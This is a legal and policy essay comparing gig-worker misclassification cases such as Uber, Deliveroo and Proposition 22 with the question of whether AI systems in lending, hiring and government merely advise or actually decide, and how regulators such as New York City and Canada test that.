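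The Supreme Court dismissed the union's appeal in November 2023, holding that the riders did not have the trade union rights that the European Convention on Human Rights gives to people in an employment relationship. The judges explained that a freedom in a contract counts against employment if it is genuine and also "actually affect[s] the way in which services are performed". They did not decide whether the committee had applied the British definition of a worker correctly, because the High Court had refused permission to argue that point more than two years before the Uber ruling.

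That second requirement is hard to reconcile with the fact that almost no riders used their right to send a substitute. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Underhill, who had dissented in the Uber case, answered that rare use may suggest a right is a sham, but that classifying people by how often they use a genuine right would be too uncertain. The Supreme Court also had evidence that Deliveroo did not dismiss these riders for rejecting orders or making themselves unavailable, whereas Uber logged drivers off for refusing trips. The earlier Pimlico Plumbers case had gone the other way, partly because a plumber could send only another of the firm's own operatives.

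Deliveroo's redesign had drawbacks. *What has the Supreme Court’s Deliveroo ruling delivered?* (2023), a commentary by the law firm Mills & Reeve, warns that arrangements genuine enough to survive scrutiny may require compromises on branding and customer experience. For example, someone unknown to Deliveroo might deliver a customer's order wearing a competitor's jacket.

The riders gained less from the substitution clause. They still couldn't negotiate their terms, they learned where an order was going only when they collected it, and Deliveroo could end their contracts on a week's notice if they were persistently slow. A rider who had never wanted a substitute got nothing useful from the clause and lost the chance of compulsory union recognition because of it. Other platforms can easily copy it. Wolters Kluwer's *Not Delivering*, an academic commentary, describes most of Deliveroo's terms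 as similar to others in the gig economy and says the substitution clause stood out.

A redesign can therefore be real and still do little for the people the rule protects:

| What changes | Delivery work | A lending desk | What the protected person gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wording | The contract allows substitutes, but a manager would turn them away | The policy names the loan officer as the decider | Nothing |
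| A feature the test counts | Riders may send substitutes, but few want to | Officers may reject the score freely, but can't see the file | Little |
| What the rule protects | Riders set their prices and win their own customers | Officers have the file, the time and the power to disagree | What lawmakers intended |

A bank whose redesign fits the last row complies with the rule, even if it acted only because its lawyers were worried. The committee was right not to treat Deliveroo's motive as decisive. If it could discount a genuine change because of a suspicious motive, no operator would have a reason to improve its review after a complaint.

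### Changing the law: Proposition 22 and New Zealand

A firm can try to change the legal test instead of its own practices. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other platforms spent more than $200 million supporting Proposition 22, which about 59% of California voters approved in November 2020. The measure classifies app-based drivers as independent contractors if the platform doesn't set their hours, doesn't require them to accept particular requests, and leaves them free to work for other platforms and in other jobs. A platform can meet these conditions and still set the fare. Whether the drivers' work is part of the platform's usual business, which decides most cases under condition B of the ABC test, no longer matters.

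In return, drivers got some benefits, including guaranteed earnings of 120% of the minimum wage. The guarantee covers only the time between accepting a request and completing it. At a $15 minimum wage, a driver who is logged on for 40 hours and busy for 25 is guaranteed $450 (25 × $18). An employee working all 40 hours would be guaranteed $600.

Several drivers and a union challenged the measure. A trial judge struck it down in 2021, an appeal court restored most of it in 2023, and the Supreme Court of California upheld it unanimously in *Castellanos v. State of California* in July 2024. California's constitution gives the legislature power over compensation for workplace injuries, and the challengers argued that voters therefore couldn't use a ballot measure to take drivers out of that system. The court held that voters could. It did not have to consider how much control the platforms exercised,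 so the ruling is not evidence that the drivers run businesses.

New Zealand's courts and parliament reached opposite results within about three months. All five Supreme Court judges agreed in *Rasier Operations BV and Others v E Tū Incorporated and Another* (2025) that four Uber drivers were employees. The majority accepted the lower courts' findings that Uber controlled the drivers closely whenever they were on the app, and that they couldn't set their price or build up goodwill. It gave no weight to terms in Uber's take-it-or-leave-it contracts that disguised the real relationship. The other two judges gave more weight to what the parties had intended but reached the same result.

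The ruling came on 17 November 2025. On 21 February 2026, the New Zealand Parliament's *Employment Relations Amendment Act 2026* (2026) came into force and removed "specified contractors" from the definition of an employee. The government had introduced the bill in June 2025, so it wasn't a reaction to the Supreme Court, though the drivers had already won in two lower courts. A person is a specified contractor if all five of these conditions hold:

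- a written agreement describes the person as an independent contractor or as not an employee
- the person may work for others, except while doing this firm's work
- the person has no set hours or minimum period of work, or may subcontract the work with only limited vetting
- the firm may not end the arrangement because the person declines extra work
- the person had a reasonable opportunity to take independent advice beforehand

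Under this gateway test, a court applies the ordinary test, which looks at the real nature of the relationship, only if the firm fails to meet one of the conditions. The conditions don't cover control over prices, routes or ratings, so a driver could be an employee in January and a contractor in March without any change in the work. Whether Uber's drivers meet the test depends mainly on what happens when they decline trips and whether they had time to get advice. The Act also provides that long hours don't count as a restriction on working for others, so a firm whose courier makes deliveries for 60 hours a week still meets that condition if the contract allows other work.

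A gateway helps genuine contractors and their clients, who can check their position against a short list of conditions. But it restores part of the contract-first method, because a firm can satisfy the first and last conditions through its paperwork. The Act also applies to existing arrangements, unless someone had already started proceedings about the person's status.

### Four ways to redesign an advisory system

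An operator usually can't get its own exemption, so it is more likely to change the system or the reviewer's job. The cheapest method is to add a reviewer and give her little time or information. If a bank's reviewer spends thirty seconds on each application instead of half an hour, the bank can record a person's name on every decision for a sixtieth of what it would cost to have a person make the decision.

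An inspector can compare outcomes from before and after the bank added a reviewer. If the software alone refused 25% of applicants and the bank still refuses almost exactly the same people, the reviewer has probably added little. The inspector can check this with a seeded-error test.

Splitting a decision into steps is harder to detect. A bank might run automatic checks on identity, income, debts and fraud risk before an officer sees an application. If each of the four checks removes 20% of the applications that reach it, about 410 of every 1,000 get to the officer. Her records will look excellent if she spends half an hour on each of those, even though nobody has considered the other 590.

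A provider that wants the EU AI Act's exemption has a reason to describe each check as a narrow procedural task, and sometimes the description is fair. For example, a bank doesn't need an officer to reject an application with no name on it. But a check that estimates fraud risk from someone's spending habits is different because it involves a judgment about the person.

The third method is to replace the recommendation with something that looks less like one. An employer's software might rank 1,000 candidates without recommending any rejections, while the recruiter has time to open only the first 50. A bank's form might arrive with "refuse" already selected, and the refusal might become final if the officer does nothing by the end of the day. Or the system might flag a loan application for further checks that take three weeks, which is in effect a refusal for an applicant who needs the money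 on Monday to buy a car for a new job.

An employer can measure a ranking's influence by hiding it, or by moving some candidates to random places in the list. If candidates the software ranked around 300th get interviews 20% of the time when moved into the top 50, but 1% of the time when left in place, their position on the list matters far more than the recruiter's opinion of them. The employer should add these candidates to the top group without removing anyone, so that no other candidate loses an interview because of the experiment.

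Finally, an operator can buy the score from an outside supplier. The supplier can then say that its customers decide, as SCHUFA did, while the operator says it can't explain a formula it doesn't own. Buying the score doesn't change what happens at the lending desk, so it shouldn't change the answer about who decides there. This holds even when the operator has an honest reason to buy, as a small bank may if it has too few past loans to build a good model. The practical problem is getting evidence, so an operator that wants to prove its reviewer's independence should make sure its contract with the supplier provides the score's version history and enough information to test the score.

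### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's law on hiring software is the best-documented example of a rule whose coverage depends on a tool's role in a decision. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers may not use such a tool in the city unless it has had a bias audit and they have given the required notices. The audit compares how candidates of different races and sexes fare, and employers must repeat it every year and post the results. Enforcement began in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, describes the law as the first of its kind in the world.

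The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city department then defined "substantially assist" narrowly. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a tool meets the definition if its output is the only factor in the decision, is the most important of several, or overrides conclusions based on other factors, including a person's judgment.

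An employer can get around this definition through the way it allocates points. Suppose it gives candidates up to 35 points for experience, 35 for qualifications and 30 for the software's score. The score is the least important factor on paper. But if every applicant has the required experience and qualifications and gets all 70 points, the software alone determines their order. The definition is based on the score's assigned weight, but its effect on a candidate's chances depends on how much it varies compared with the other factors.

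Companies judge for themselves whether New York City's AI audit law covers them, as Consumer Reports points out. Few concluded that it did, or at least few acted on that conclusion. Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, could find published audit results from only five companies by September 2023. *Null Compliance* checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 of the required notices, so fewer than 5% had posted an audit.

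The other 373 employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may have used no such software, and others may have used it in a way that fell outside the definition. Nobody could tell which from their websites, and the study's title refers to this problem. The figures therefore can't show how many employers redesigned their hiring to escape the law.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found 17 potential problems at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an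 article from a technology vendor. The department received two complaints in two years. The auditors also made twelve test calls to the city about the law, and the city misdirected 75% of them.

The number of complaints was low because candidates usually don't know that software screened them unless the employer tells them. According to the Comptroller's press release, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post audits. An employer that ignored the law completely was therefore less likely to attract attention than one that posted a poor audit, so employers hardly needed to redesign anything.

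The department has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better handling of calls would help candidates who already suspect a problem. To find employers that disclose nothing, inspectors would have to choose companies at random and ask what software they use, much as Minnesota's auditors did with payrolls.

### Which countermeasures work

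Legislators can void terms meant to exclude a rule, as the British ban on contracting out does. For advisory systems, they could similarly deny legal effect to a policy statement that "the officer makes the final decision". This is easy and worth doing, but it works only against firms that change their wording and not their practice. It would not have helped Deliveroo's riders, because their right to send a substitute was genuine.

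Treating linked steps as one decision addresses the problem of firms splitting decisions up, because the classifier then counts how many people a reviewer considered across all the steps. If the officer in the earlier example refuses 110 of the 410 applicants who reach her, the bank has refused 700 people. Automatic checks refused 590 of them, or 84%, so the bank can't describe its refusals as human decisions. The same count works if an outside supplier runs some of the checks.

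It is hard to decide which steps belong together. A rule that linked every step would make a bank responsible for an advertisement that an applicant never saw. A reasonable rule would cover only the steps from the person's application to the final answer. It would leave out checks that apply a fixed legal requirement, such as a minimum age, if someone can correct factual mistakes.

Retesting after each change is the main protection against temporary improvements. Employers can also use small changes to wear down their opponents. Davidov points out in *Using AI to Mitigate the Employee Misclassification Problem* (2024) that even a broad judgment about a platform's drivers may leave the company free to adjust its model and make the drivers start again. An advisory system that is changed should therefore keep its old classification until the operator shows that the new arrangement is different.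 An operator that has improved its review can show this quickly with new test results.

A later redesign also shouldn't affect how earlier decisions are judged. The Deliveroo committee could set the old contract aside because the union wanted recognition for the future. But if a bank refused an applicant in March, the applicant's complaint is about how the bank worked in March, even if it hired 40 more officers in April.

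How well a penalty deters avoidance depends heavily on the chance of detection. In the lending example from the worked cases, proper human review costs the bank an extra £160,000 a month, or £1.92 million a year. If the bank has a 5% chance of being caught each year, the penalty must exceed £38.4 million to make avoidance unprofitable. If the chance is 50%, the threshold falls to £3.84 million. Local Law 144 sets penalties of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. A year of use without an audit could therefore cost around $550,000, which would worry many employers if they expected to be caught.

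### Approval in advance

Davidov, a labour law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, thinks most remedies for misclassification come too late. Employers can classify someone as a contractor, and the label stands until a court rules otherwise. Few workers sue, because they don't know the law, can't afford a lawyer or fear losing future work. He expects presumptions of employment to have little effect, because a presumption helps only workers who get to court.

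His proposal reverses the starting point by requiring a firm to treat everyone it engages as an employee unless it first gets approval to treat that person as a contractor, with exemptions for brief one-off jobs. The firm would answer questions about the actual working arrangements on a government website. An AI system trained on past judgments would then predict how a court would classify the person, and approve contractor status if it predicted that outcome with at least 51% certainty. The worker would receive the firm's answers and could confidentially ask for a new assessment. Either side could still go to court, where the approval would carry no weight.

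Davidov relies on AI because officials couldn't examine every contractor by hand. He cites a study in which AI systems predicted the outcomes of Canadian cases with more than 90% accuracy. Enforcement would be much easier because an inspector would only have to check whether a firm has an approval, rather than establish who controls whom. A firm that lied on the form or didn't apply would face a significant penalty.

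He recognises that a firm could keep adjusting its answers until it learned which changes would get it over the 51% threshold. He replies that approval doesn't protect the firm from a lawsuit. This isn't very reassuring, because his case for the proposal rests on how rarely workers sue. Random inspections of approved firms would be a better safeguard.

Approval in advance might work better for advisory AI systems than for contractors. A single lending system at a bank can handle 16,000 applications a month, so officials would have far fewer systems to examine than individual contracts, and could examine them without automated help. They would have to do so at least at first, because courts have decided too few cases about AI decision authority to train a reliable predictor. Until the system was approved, the bank would have to treat it as the decider and give applicants whatever rights follow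 from that.

Officials couldn't rely on a form, though, because a bank can truthfully report that its officers have authority to reject the score and leave out that they never do. The application should include results from seeded-error tests and the number of refusals that no person considered. The approval should lapse after any change that calls for a new test. This would be expensive for a small lender, so it makes most sense for systems that affect many people or very serious decisions.

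Operators would still aim for whatever threshold officials set. A bank can change the weight it assigns to a score by editing a spreadsheet, but it can raise the share of wrong refusals that its officers catch in unannounced tests only by giving them the documents and time to catch more.

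## Where the comparison with workers breaks down

Employment law relies heavily on workers like Aslam and Farrar to enforce it. They knew what Uber paid them and what happened when they refused trips, and they stood to gain the minimum wage by suing. When a bank wrongly calls its credit-scoring system advisory, there may be nobody with both the knowledge and the incentive to sue. The comparison between drivers and reviewers is also weakened by differences in the purpose of the rules, the causes of deference and the evidence available.

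### Who would bring the case?

The loan officer keeps her salary whether the system is labeled as advising or deciding, and she may be content to follow its score. Albright, an economist, studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. One explanation that fits these results is that judges face less blame if a released defendant commits a crime, because they can point to the recommendation. A loan officer who follows the score can similarly point to it when a borrower defaults.

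The refused applicant has a reason to sue, but she sees only a letter with the loan officer's name on it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, warns in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that people may not know when they are subject to automated decisions. A right to request human review afterwards only partly solves this. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, a survey of 41 laws and policy documents, Green (2021) objects that this puts the burden on people whom a decision has already harmed, many of whom lack both the knowledge and the means to use the right.

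Lawmakers can help more people bring claims by requiring notice. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). A candidate who knows that software was involved can at least ask what it did. But the EU has made claims harder to bring than it once planned. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have adapted court procedure to the difficulty of proving what an AI system did. The AI Act's oversight duties for systems in the listed high-risk areas now start only in December 2027. Until then, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) concludes, contracts will determine whether human oversight is real, if anything does. But a loan applicant is not a party to the contract between the bank and its software supplier.

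The best reply is that individual claims are only one way to enforce a rule.

| | What starts a case | What evidence is available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual claims | Someone suspects that no person judged their case | Their own letters, then whatever a court orders the operator to disclose | Few people know enough to start |
| Inspectors | A complaint, or random selection | Records of all cases, and tests on reviewers if the law allows them | They need staff, skill and legal powers |
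| Auditors | A fixed schedule, or a condition of approval | Whatever the operator has to show them | The operator may choose and pay them |

The fast lending desk in the worked cases wrongly refuses 376 applicants a month. If one in a hundred of them complained, the bank would receive about four complaints and could quietly give all four people loans. An inspector who planted 200 errors and found that the officers caught 12 would have evidence about the whole desk.

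But that inspector has to be competent, and state auditors found New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from the compliance vendor RiskTemplate, describes the auditors' 13 recommendations as a push for the city to look for violations itself. Inspectors also need a standard to check against. An EDPS (2026) checklist on human intervention calls for clearly defined, documented oversight, with more formal and robust processes where the risk is high. Inspectors should also have the power to run tests, because an operator can have good documentation for a bad review process.

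Enforcement would therefore have to depend more on inspectors than it does in employment law. Individual claims would still be useful, mostly because they can reveal which operators to inspect.

### What is the limit on delegation for?

Lord Leggatt could interpret the minimum wage legislation in light of its purpose because he had no doubt that it existed to protect people in a weak position. A rule requiring human involvement in a decision may not have such a clear purpose. It remains uncertain whether a human's presence makes someone accountable or is largely symbolic (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

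Green goes further and argues that such rules have contradictory purposes. Governments adopt algorithms to make decisions consistent, then require human oversight to keep them flexible. His example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, could inform a judge's sentence but not determine it. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green replies that a risk score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that may not change any. A later judge who tried to apply the rule according to its purpose would get little help from the ruling.

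Lawmakers can fix this by choosing one purpose and stating it. The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that draws on law, psychology and computer science, similarly judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and accounts for the risks that human intervention introduces. *Better together* examines human oversight under the EU AI Act as a means to fairness.

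Suppose a loan officer studies every file, reaches her own view and makes slightly more mistakes than the software would have made alone. Her review fails a rule meant to improve accuracy but satisfies one that entitles each applicant to have a person consider their circumstances. Whether it satisfies a fairness rule depends on whether her mistakes fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Only the rule about individual consideration requires evidence about who decides.

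Where lawmakers haven't chosen, a court can still reject a reading that would make the rule easy to evade, as the European judges did in the SCHUFA case. That is enough to defeat an empty label, but it doesn't establish how good a reviewer has to be, so the worker cases can't settle that question.

### Deference that nobody ordered

Uber designed the ten-minute log-off for drivers who refused trips. A reviewer, however, may defer to a system although nobody has told her to.

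In 2017 Durham Constabulary, a police force in the north of England, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. According to the EDPS, officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS cites the case as an example of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when one has the authority to overrule it. Officers may also think they lack the expertise to disagree, or fear the consequences of overruling the tool if it turns out to be right.

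An operator could increase deference by buying better software. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters who worked with low-quality AI learned to interact with it better and improved their performance, and that the more experienced recruiters drove this effect. He suggests that getting the best from people and AI together may sometimes require a worse AI. If control makes a driver a worker, it seems strange to find equivalent control in an office where the manager bought good software and staff came to trust it.

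A court can find that a company controls its workers without finding a bad motive. Lord Leggatt accepted that Uber had a commercial reason for penalising drivers who refused trips, and still counted the penalties as control. Likewise, a bank that gives an officer 80 applications a day has chosen her workload, even if it only meant to save money.

This reply doesn't cover an officer who has the full file and half an hour, wouldn't suffer for disagreeing, and copies the score because she trusts it. Nobody controls her the way Uber controlled its drivers. The applicant is still in the same position as at the fast desk, because no person has judged the application. The classifier should therefore treat the system as deciding, but on the basis of the rule that protects applicants, not any likeness to employment.

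It helps to keep classification separate from blame. A bank that didn't know its officers were copying the score should have to correct the problem, while a bank that has seen a catch rate of 6% and still calls the system advisory deserves a penalty. The EDPS similarly proposes a "presumption of automation by default" where reviewers rely heavily on recommendations, so that the operator treats the system as if it were acting on its own and adds effective oversight. It offers this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

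Reviewers also have a reason to care about the label, because they can be blamed for a system's errors. Green describes the case of a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The vendors and the police chief blamed the people who had used the system, and the police department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the vendors were responsible for its adoption. A loan officer who realises that she could be disciplined because she officially "had the final say" may be more willing to tell an inspector how loan decisions are really made.

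### Authority in several hands

A court has to decide whether or not a driver is a worker, but several people may share authority over a loan. A risk committee sets the cutoff score, a designer chooses which option the screen selects by default, a manager lists the reasons that officers may give, and the officer signs. A test that considers only whether the officer or the system decides leaves out the committee, the designer and the manager.

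Suppose the committee raises the cutoff from 600 to 620, so the bank refuses 50 more of every 1,000 applicants. People chose the cutoff deliberately, but nobody considered any of those 50 applications. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two conditions for human control. Tracking means that a system's behaviour responds to a human's reasons. Tracing means that the behaviour can be traced to a human who understood it and could influence it. The new cutoff meets both, since the refusals follow the committee's reasons and its members understood what they were changing. The bank's lending policy is therefore under human control, although no human decides the 50 applications. Classifying a case as "the system decides" should mean only that no person judged that individual case.

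Employment lawyers face a milder version of the same problem. A firm's control over a driver is also a matter of degree, but a judge must still decide whether the firm owes the minimum wage. A rule that entitles applicants to a person's judgment likewise needs a yes or no answer for each kind of application. A rule about accountability doesn't need one, and for that purpose the classifier should list who set the cutoff, the defaults and the options, and who could have changed them. The list would link the committee to the 50 refusals, which a verdict about the loan officer would not do.

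### A single large choice, or no reviewer at all

Most of the tests for deference need many similar cases. A finance minister who asks an AI system whether to rescue a failing bank will make that choice once, so nobody can test the minister's deference by hiding the advice in a random half of cases.

Her agreement rate over a year would be weak evidence that the system influenced her. Suppose she follows its advice on all six of her major choices. If she would have reached the same answer on her own 70% of the time, and the six choices were unrelated, there is about a 12% chance (0.7⁶) that she would agree with it on all six without any influence. Nobody knows the 70% figure either. The Wisconsin court faced the same problem when it accepted that the trial judge would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS, which nobody can check from a single case.

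This is a serious gap. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment describes politicians who formally decide but rely on AI for advice, and their choices are of this kind.

A classifier can still examine whether the minister got advice from people who hadn't seen the system's answer, who chose the options she saw, and whether her officials could rerun the analysis with different assumptions and did so. She could also write down a provisional view before seeing the recommendation. Green cites experiments in which this step improved algorithm-assisted decisions, and it also leaves a record. If she wrote "rescue" on Monday and chose to let the bank fail on Tuesday, the notes would show that the advice probably changed her mind, and her reasons might show whether she had tested it. Officials could also put a deliberately flawed recommendation into a training exercise, though a minister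 may think harder in an exercise than in a real crisis.

It will often be unclear whether the system decides or advises. At a bank, the presumption that the system decides can settle unclear cases, and the bank can then fix its process. But it would make little sense to cancel a government's bank rescue because the minister's notes lacked detail. A duty to get independent human advice before such choices would be easier to check and would do more good.

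AI agents that act on their own cause a different problem, because no reviewer sees each case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes three common models of oversight. A human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. According to the paper, all three were designed for systems whose output goes to a human.

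Suppose a retailer's agent handles 5,000 refund requests a day, passing 50 to a supervisor and deciding the other 4,950 itself. It takes no elaborate test to reject the label "advisory" here. The retailer is more likely to call the agent "supervised", but that can be false too. Even if the supervisor handles her 50 requests carefully, they aren't evidence about the rest. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand unusual cases to a human, since it may not detect when a case is beyond its abilities. An inspector could plant requests that the agent ought to pass on and count how many reach the supervisor. This method comes from the lending desk. The comparison with workers adds little, because most requests involve no human whose role corresponds to the driver's.

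### When showing independence makes decisions worse

A reviewer who knows an inspector is looking for independent judgment may start rejecting good advice. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) provides direct evidence that people do this when others can see how much they rely on AI.

In one experiment, a researcher hired 450 freelance workers to categorise images. They gave an initial answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then switch to it. An evaluator's ratings helped decide which of them would get a second job at double the pay. Workers who knew that the evaluator would see only their final accuracy switched in 30.5% of cases, and their accuracy was 79.1%. Those who knew that the evaluator would also see how often they had switched did so in 26.2% of cases. They were no better at choosing when to switch, and their accuracy was lower, at 76.4%.

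The workers knew that the evaluators had been told to judge only how accurate each worker would be in another round of the same task, but their worry was still realistic. When Almog later had workers rate one another, with pay that depended on the accuracy of the person they were matched with, adopting three more recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than getting one answer wrong. The effect is fairly small, and sorting images is very different from lending. But the pressure on a loan officer could well be greater, because an inspector might be looking for disagreement and Almog's evaluators weren't.

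Green cites European and British guidance warning that a decision may count as solely automated if the human agrees with the algorithm too often. Suppose an inspector treats any override rate below 10% as suspicious. A system recommends 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong, and the officers can't tell which. If they override 100 at random to reach the target, they will correct about 10 mistakes and make about 90 new ones, raising the total from 100 to about 180.

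Many human overrides of algorithms may be little better than random. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to highly salient events.

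So an inspector should never set a target for overrides. Random overriding does not raise a reviewer's score on a seeded-error test that also counts wrongly rejected recommendations. The performance of the judges who beat the algorithm also supports the draft test's requirement of separate information. A bank could use seeded-error test results to find officers who outperform its algorithm as those judges did.

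This answers the complaint about measurement, but it doesn't show that human decisions are worth having. If careful officers with the full file still make more mistakes than the software, a rule that requires them to decide leads to more wrong refusals and bad loans. Only the purpose of the rule can justify those extra mistakes. For a routine decision under fixed criteria, with a well-tested system, Green himself would rely mostly or entirely on the algorithm.

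### Dropping the question: Canada's directive

Given these difficulties, lawmakers could attach duties to any system that assists or replaces human judgment, instead of asking who decides. Canada's federal government has done this for its own departments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an automated decision system as any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". New systems have had to comply since April 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

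The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the directive applies to software that gives an officer a recommendation, a score or even a summary of a client's information, although the officer makes the final decision. It doesn't apply to software that only carries out a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, or checks that a form is complete.

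A department must assess the system's impact and publish the results before using the system. The assessment assigns one of four levels, from little or no impact to very high impact, and higher levels carry more duties. Under the 2023 text, at least one qualified expert must review a level II system, and the department must notify clients in plain language. A level IV system needs review by at least two experts and approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. In June 2025 the government amended the directive to strengthen transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials.

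This approach has a large advantage over any test of decision authority. A department can't avoid the duties by adding a reviewer who signs everything, because the system is covered with or without one. Nobody has to measure how much the reviewer defers to the system before deciding whether clients should receive notice or an explanation. The duties also fall on a senior official responsible for the programme, which partly answers Green's complaint that oversight rules leave front-line staff to take the blame.

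The drawback is that the directive also covers systems whose reviewers do excellent work, as Colorado's 2024 wording would have done. Scaling the duties to the impact keeps this tolerable. The directive also doesn't bind the Canada Revenue Agency or the armed forces, and it excludes national security systems. It applies only to administrative decisions, which affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. For systems that support policy decisions, the guide only invites departments to comply voluntarily, so a minister's single large choice falls outside the directive's requirements. The directive is also an internal government policy. The Treasury Board determines the consequences of non-compliance, and a private bank or employer has no such body above it.

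The directive also requires some classification. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. Suppose an officer has six minutes to approve or refuse a benefit at level III and always follows the system's recommendation. She formally makes the final decision, but somebody still has to find out whether she makes it in practice.

Green counts the Canadian directive among the policies that rely on human discretion without evidence that it works. The research he reviewed mostly suggests that people can't reliably catch an algorithm's errors, although he notes one exception in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of them. In later work that further supports his view, EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission team, reports that hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were just as likely to follow an AI system's advice whether or not its designers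 had programmed it to be fair.

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency that wants to adopt an algorithm. The agency would first have to justify using one at all. If it planned to rely on human oversight, it would also have to show through experiments, eventually with the staff who do the job, that people can oversee the system and that decisions improve. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, does before a department may use surveillance technology.

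A control test covers only part of what his proposal requires, because even a perfect reviewer wouldn't justify a use of AI that violates people's rights. But an agency that wants to keep a human decision-maker would need much the same evidence under his proposal as under the draft test.
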